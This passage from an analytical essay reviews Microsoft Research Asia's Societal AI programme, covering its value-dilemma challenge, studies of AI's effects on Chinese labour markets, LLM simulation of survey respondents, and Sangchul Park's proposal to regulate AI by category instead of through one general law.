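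The ability scales come closer to Zhu's standard, since most of their authors work at universities. But a Microsoft grant programme supported the research, and Hernández-Orallo's website lists a new project with MSRA, AgentGuard. The best safeguard is that the rubrics and code are open, so outsiders can repeat the work. *Scales++* (2025) reuses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, though reusing them does not amount to an independent check.

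### Dilemmas with correct answers

In its latest effort on values, MSRA invited outsiders to write the questions. According to Microsoft Research's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026), students and researchers could submit realistic dilemmas between 7 May and 31 August 2026, each with a proposed answer and a justification. Accepted entries earn 200 or 500 yuan and may join a dataset for alignment research. The Challenge addresses a gap that Duan and colleagues acknowledged in their own work, which tested one principle at a time, mostly in English-speaking settings, although people often have to weigh several principles. The Challenge's opening example is a conflict between honesty and kindness.

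The problem is how the dilemmas are selected. AI models first attempt each one, and only the dilemmas they "cannot answer correctly" go on to academic experts, who judge difficulty, originality, logic and justification. The announcement doesn't specify who decides what is correct, but the standard is probably the entrant's own answer.

Suppose that is how it works, that reasonable people split 60 to 40 on whether to tell a dying man a painful family secret, and that the models side with the majority. The first stage would eliminate an entrant who proposes the majority's answer, because the models got it "right", and advance one who proposes the minority's. On contested questions it would therefore collect minority opinions and label them correct. The experts might notice, but a minority opinion can be original, logical and well justified, so they would have no clear reason under their criteria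 to reject it.

Even a hard dilemma has some wrong answers, such as one that overlooks a fact or misreads the law, and a dataset of such mistakes would be useful. The team has used a yes-or-no standard before. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as correct if it "aligns with human values" and as incorrect otherwise. This standard works for a bomb threat, which nearly everyone condemns, but not for a conflict between honesty and kindness, which are both human values. It also fits poorly with Microsoft Research's announcement, which describes the Societal AI group's interest in moving "beyond producing correct answers" to decisions that are reasonable and fair in context.

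The Value Compass platform already lets users weigh values differently, and the Challenge could also allow for such differences. MSRA could ask people from several countries which answers to each dilemma they would accept, and record the share who accept each one. A model would then fail a dilemma only if it overlooked something important or gave an answer that almost nobody accepted.

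## AI's effects on work, social science and law

Three of the white paper's ten questions are about work, the methods of social science, and regulation. They are open-ended, but several of the programme's invited speakers have given definite answers.

### Who gains from AI at work

The white paper expresses the hope that AI will complement people's abilities, a principle it calls synergy. Yu Xie, the Princeton sociologist who spoke at the 2023 workshop (not Xing Xie, who leads the programme), expects AI to widen inequality. He lectured on this for MSRA in March 2025. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (Xie and Avila, 2024) sets out the full argument, which it calls speculative, and takes as its model Daniel Bell's 1973 book on the coming of post-industrial society.

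Xie and Avila start from the rule that AI will probably take over a job if another worker could easily do it. A research assistant who cleans data and summarises articles is easy to replace, but a professor is harder to replace because the job mixes many tasks, involves dealing with people and produces work that others associate with the professor by name. Clients may also pay extra for a human even when a machine is available, which they call the human premium.

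Xie and Avila therefore expect professions to survive but career ladders to disappear. A law firm would keep its well-known partners but hire fewer paralegals and new graduates, making it unclear where future partners would come from. Law or accounting could become like painting, which once had a proper apprenticeship and now mostly requires people to train at their own expense. They expect the heaviest losses among middle-income workers such as teachers, accountants and programmers, and see less immediate danger for manual and personal-service workers.

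The boldest part of the conjecture is that if machines supply knowledge cheaply, personal ties, identity and soft skills such as communication will matter more, and parents will try to pass those on instead of investing in schooling as they do now. Education is the main source of advantage in the present economy, as land was in farming societies and capital and skill were in industrial ones. Inequality between countries would also grow, because AI is easiest to develop in countries with a large market and a large body of text in their own language, above all the United States and China.

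Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Xie and Avila illustrate the human premium by noting that Americans who earn over $75,000 are more likely to pay a person to prepare their tax return, even though cheap software exists. But people with higher incomes tend to have more complicated taxes, so they may be paying for expertise that the software lacks.

The white paper's hope could also be fulfilled even if the conjecture is true. AI could complement a senior lawyer while replacing her trainee, so that the firm achieved synergy and inequality still grew. The two positions differ mainly on who benefits, which the principle of synergy does not specify.

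### What employers in China have asked for

MSRA's own contribution to this dispute is Tianguang Meng's project on the occupational impact of LLMs in China. Microsoft Research lists the project's title but no method or findings, so the programme has so far only raised the question of how AI affects work. At the November 2024 workshop, Meng presented a study of government rather than jobs, a randomised experiment in which people considered scenarios where public policy was made with automated decisions. According to Microsoft Research, automation increased people's sense of being politically competent and their trust in policymaking, though trust did not rise equally for everyone.

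*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) used three language models (GPT-4 and the Chinese models InternLM and GLM) to rate how exposed each occupation is to LLMs, based on the official description of the work. The models rated white-collar occupations with higher pay and more education as the most exposed. This does not necessarily contradict Xie and Avila, who expect the middle to suffer most, because exposure is not the same as replacement. On their account, a senior lawyer can be highly exposed and still safe because clients want her in particular. Researchers need data on hiring to test that.

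Two Chinese studies from 2026 use job advertisements. Qin He and Xinyue Li (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* ("Generative AI and the Divergence of Firms' Labour Demand"), treated the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment and compared how job advertisements for different occupations changed over 2022 and 2023. Demand for routine occupations shrank considerably more than demand for non-routine ones. The effect was stronger for posts that required no experience, which is the best support so far for the idea that career ladders are disappearing.

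Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响* ("The Effect of Large Language Models on Labour Demand"), studied job advertisements by listed companies in the year before and the year after the release of Chinese LLMs. The share of advertisements for occupations that complement AI rose, in line with the white paper's hopes. Companies, especially those with more resources, also offered higher pay and demanded more education and experience. Liao and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between workers with different skills. The study therefore supports the prediction of inequality, but not the prediction that knowledge will count for less, because employers wanted more education and cognitive skill.

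Requirements may also be higher because China's universities have expanded faster than suitable jobs have appeared, so employers have a surplus of graduates to choose from and can ask for more. Peking University BiMBA, a business school, studied applications on a recruitment site and found that the applicant's education did not match the job in 40–45% of them. The mismatch was easing in occupations highly exposed to AI, which again is not what one would expect if formal knowledge were losing its value there.

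The evidence on the middle of the skill range is mixed. Zhang (2024), in *从自动化技术到生成式人工智能* ("From Automation to Generative AI"), found that technology had replaced few workers at either end, as Xie and Avila would predict, but that LLMs mainly affected professionals and people of higher social class, along with women and the young. Researchers at ShanghaiTech University are more optimistic than Xie and Avila and reject the idea that jobs will disappear, according to Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition* (2026). Their database covers 65,200 tasks and 1,267 occupations. They rate occupations both by exposure to AI and by how far people complement it, which is sensible because high exposure alone could mean that AI either helps workers or replaces them.

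Job advertisements only show what employers ask for, not whom they hire or promote. The two hiring studies also cover only the first year or so of LLMs, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. Tracking the same workers for several years would be a better test. If Xie and Avila are right, firms will hire fewer juniors and promote fewer people from within in exposed occupations, and the extra pay for a degree will shrink while the extra pay for soft skills grows. The prediction about degrees is the most likely to fail, at least in the next few years.

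### Language models in place of human subjects

Social scientists can use LLMs in fairly uncontroversial ways, such as sorting large amounts of text. Diyi Yang's lecture for the programme covered tests of 13 models on 24 standard computational social science tasks. Using a model as a substitute for human research subjects is more disputed.

In the simplest version, a researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 60-year-old farmer with conservative views, and asks it to answer a survey as that person. The researcher repeats this with a set of descriptions that matches the make-up of a population. In a more elaborate version, many simulated people talk or trade with one another. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University told the November 2024 workshop that such experiments could be cheap and easy to reproduce.

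James Evans made the case for simulation in a lecture for the programme in September 2024. Models have read enormous amounts of online text and can reproduce the views and style of many social groups, so in his view they could simulate "empirically realistic, culturally situated human subjects". He also counted nine characteristics of current models that make the simulations less realistic. His abstract for Microsoft Research names four, which might cause trouble in the following ways:

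- Atemporality: a model mixes text from many years, so it is hard to get the opinions of a voter in 2010 without hindsight.
- Social acceptability bias: a model gives respectable answers where a real person might admit to a prejudice.
- Response uniformity: simulated people resemble one another too closely.
- Poverty of sensory experience: a model has read about hunger or back pain but has never felt either.

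Uniform simulated responses are especially awkward because an average can hide the uniformity. Suppose half of a population rates a politician at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80. If every simulated person gives a rating between 45 and 55, the average is still right at about 50, but a sociologist studying polarisation would wrongly conclude that everybody is lukewarm about the politician.

Evans thinks researchers can work around each flaw, and he wants continuing research on methods to keep up with the models. This is more cautious than simply replacing respondents with models. It also seems slightly at odds with his May 2023 keynote, in which, according to Microsoft Research, he urged people to think of AI as "computational alien intelligences" rather than artificial humans. Such an intelligence could still imitate people well, but a realistic answer is no evidence that the model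 reached it as a person would, so researchers have to check the simulation against real people for each new use.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran such a check in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later. The model matched their first answers 85% as well as they did when they retook the survey. For instance, if someone repeated 80% of her first answers, the model would match about 68% of her first answers.

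This is impressive, and it is fair to compare the model with people's own consistency, since nobody answers a survey identically twice. But the method needs a long interview with each person it simulates. It can extend a survey to further questions, but it can't replace the respondents, as the cheap version Xu hopes for would. Simulated people built only from demographic descriptions were less accurate.

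Researchers could settle much of the dispute by publishing simulated results before the real survey takes place, so that the real answers cannot be in the training data. They should compare the spread of answers and the differences between groups as well as the averages. Simulations will remain hardest to check where they would be most useful, for people who are hard to survey and for events that have not happened yet.

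The programme has produced its own work on this question, most of it on methods. At the November 2024 workshop, Jindong Wang of MSRA presented a project that uses generative AI to simulate competition in society. Renhe Jiang of the University of Tokyo showed how a model can infer a person's habits and motives from real activity data, then generate their daily movements through a city. Xu's team cut costs by giving easy reasoning steps to a small model and hard ones to a large one. These tools are useful, but it is much less clear what anyone has learned about society from them.

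### One law for AI or several

Sangchul Park, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, argued in a May 2023 lecture for MSRA that general AI laws rest on a mistake he calls "AI monism". He said that lawmakers treat AI systems as alike, look for common causes of the harm they do, and then impose one package of rules on every system they consider "high-risk". He was referring to the European Union's draft AI Act, an American bill and a South Korean one. Park considers it irrational to make systems that pose different dangers comply with every rule on safety, fairness and privacy. He proposed four initial categories, which he said were open to revision as evidence comes in.

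| Category | Examples | What the law should focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents | Self-driving cars, robots | Accidents: testing, safety warnings, event recorders and kill switches |
| Discriminative models | Credit scoring, hiring | Unfair allocation: disclosing how much features such as race or gender change the result |
| Generative models | Language models, AI-made content | Liability for using data and for harmful output, without causing excessive moderation |
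| Identification and diagnosis | Face recognition, medical scans | Quality where safety depends on it, privacy, surveillance and security |

Park is right that a kill switch does little for someone a credit-scoring program has treated unfairly. Unnecessary duties also cost money, which hurts small companies most. But his categories assume that different systems do different jobs, which was truer of AI in early 2023 than it is now. An AI agent built on a language model can read job applications, rank the candidates, write the rejection letters and book the interviews, so it would fall into three of Park's four categories. If all three sets of rules applied, the company would face something close to the general package that Park wanted to avoid.

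An advantage of a general law is that it covers new kinds of systems before anyone adds a category for them. Some duties, such as keeping records and testing for errors, also make sense for almost any system that makes important decisions about people.

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is less uniform than Park's criticism of the draft suggests. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves cars and aircraft largely to existing safety rules. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

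Park's objection still applies to the Act's rules on high-risk systems. A program that marks exams and one that helps to control a power grid are subject to the same categories of requirements, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Providers may consider a system's purpose when deciding how to comply, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

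Regulators could eventually settle much of this by recording, for each kind of system, what a duty costs and how often it reveals a fault that the developer then corrects. If human oversight caught many errors in medical diagnosis and almost none in credit scoring, Park would have a strong case for separate rules. If the same few duties were worth their cost for every kind of system, a general law would be better, perhaps with short additions for particular uses.

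The programme has not collected evidence of this kind. Its legal work is mainly arguments and comparisons. Park returned in November 2024 to compare American, Chinese, European and Korean rules. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University discussed how far countries could make their rules compatible, which is also part of the white paper's question. Rita Matulionyte's work was closer to the empirical research needed to address the dispute. Her team surveyed the public on when creators should disclose their use of AI, depending on how much of the content it had produced.
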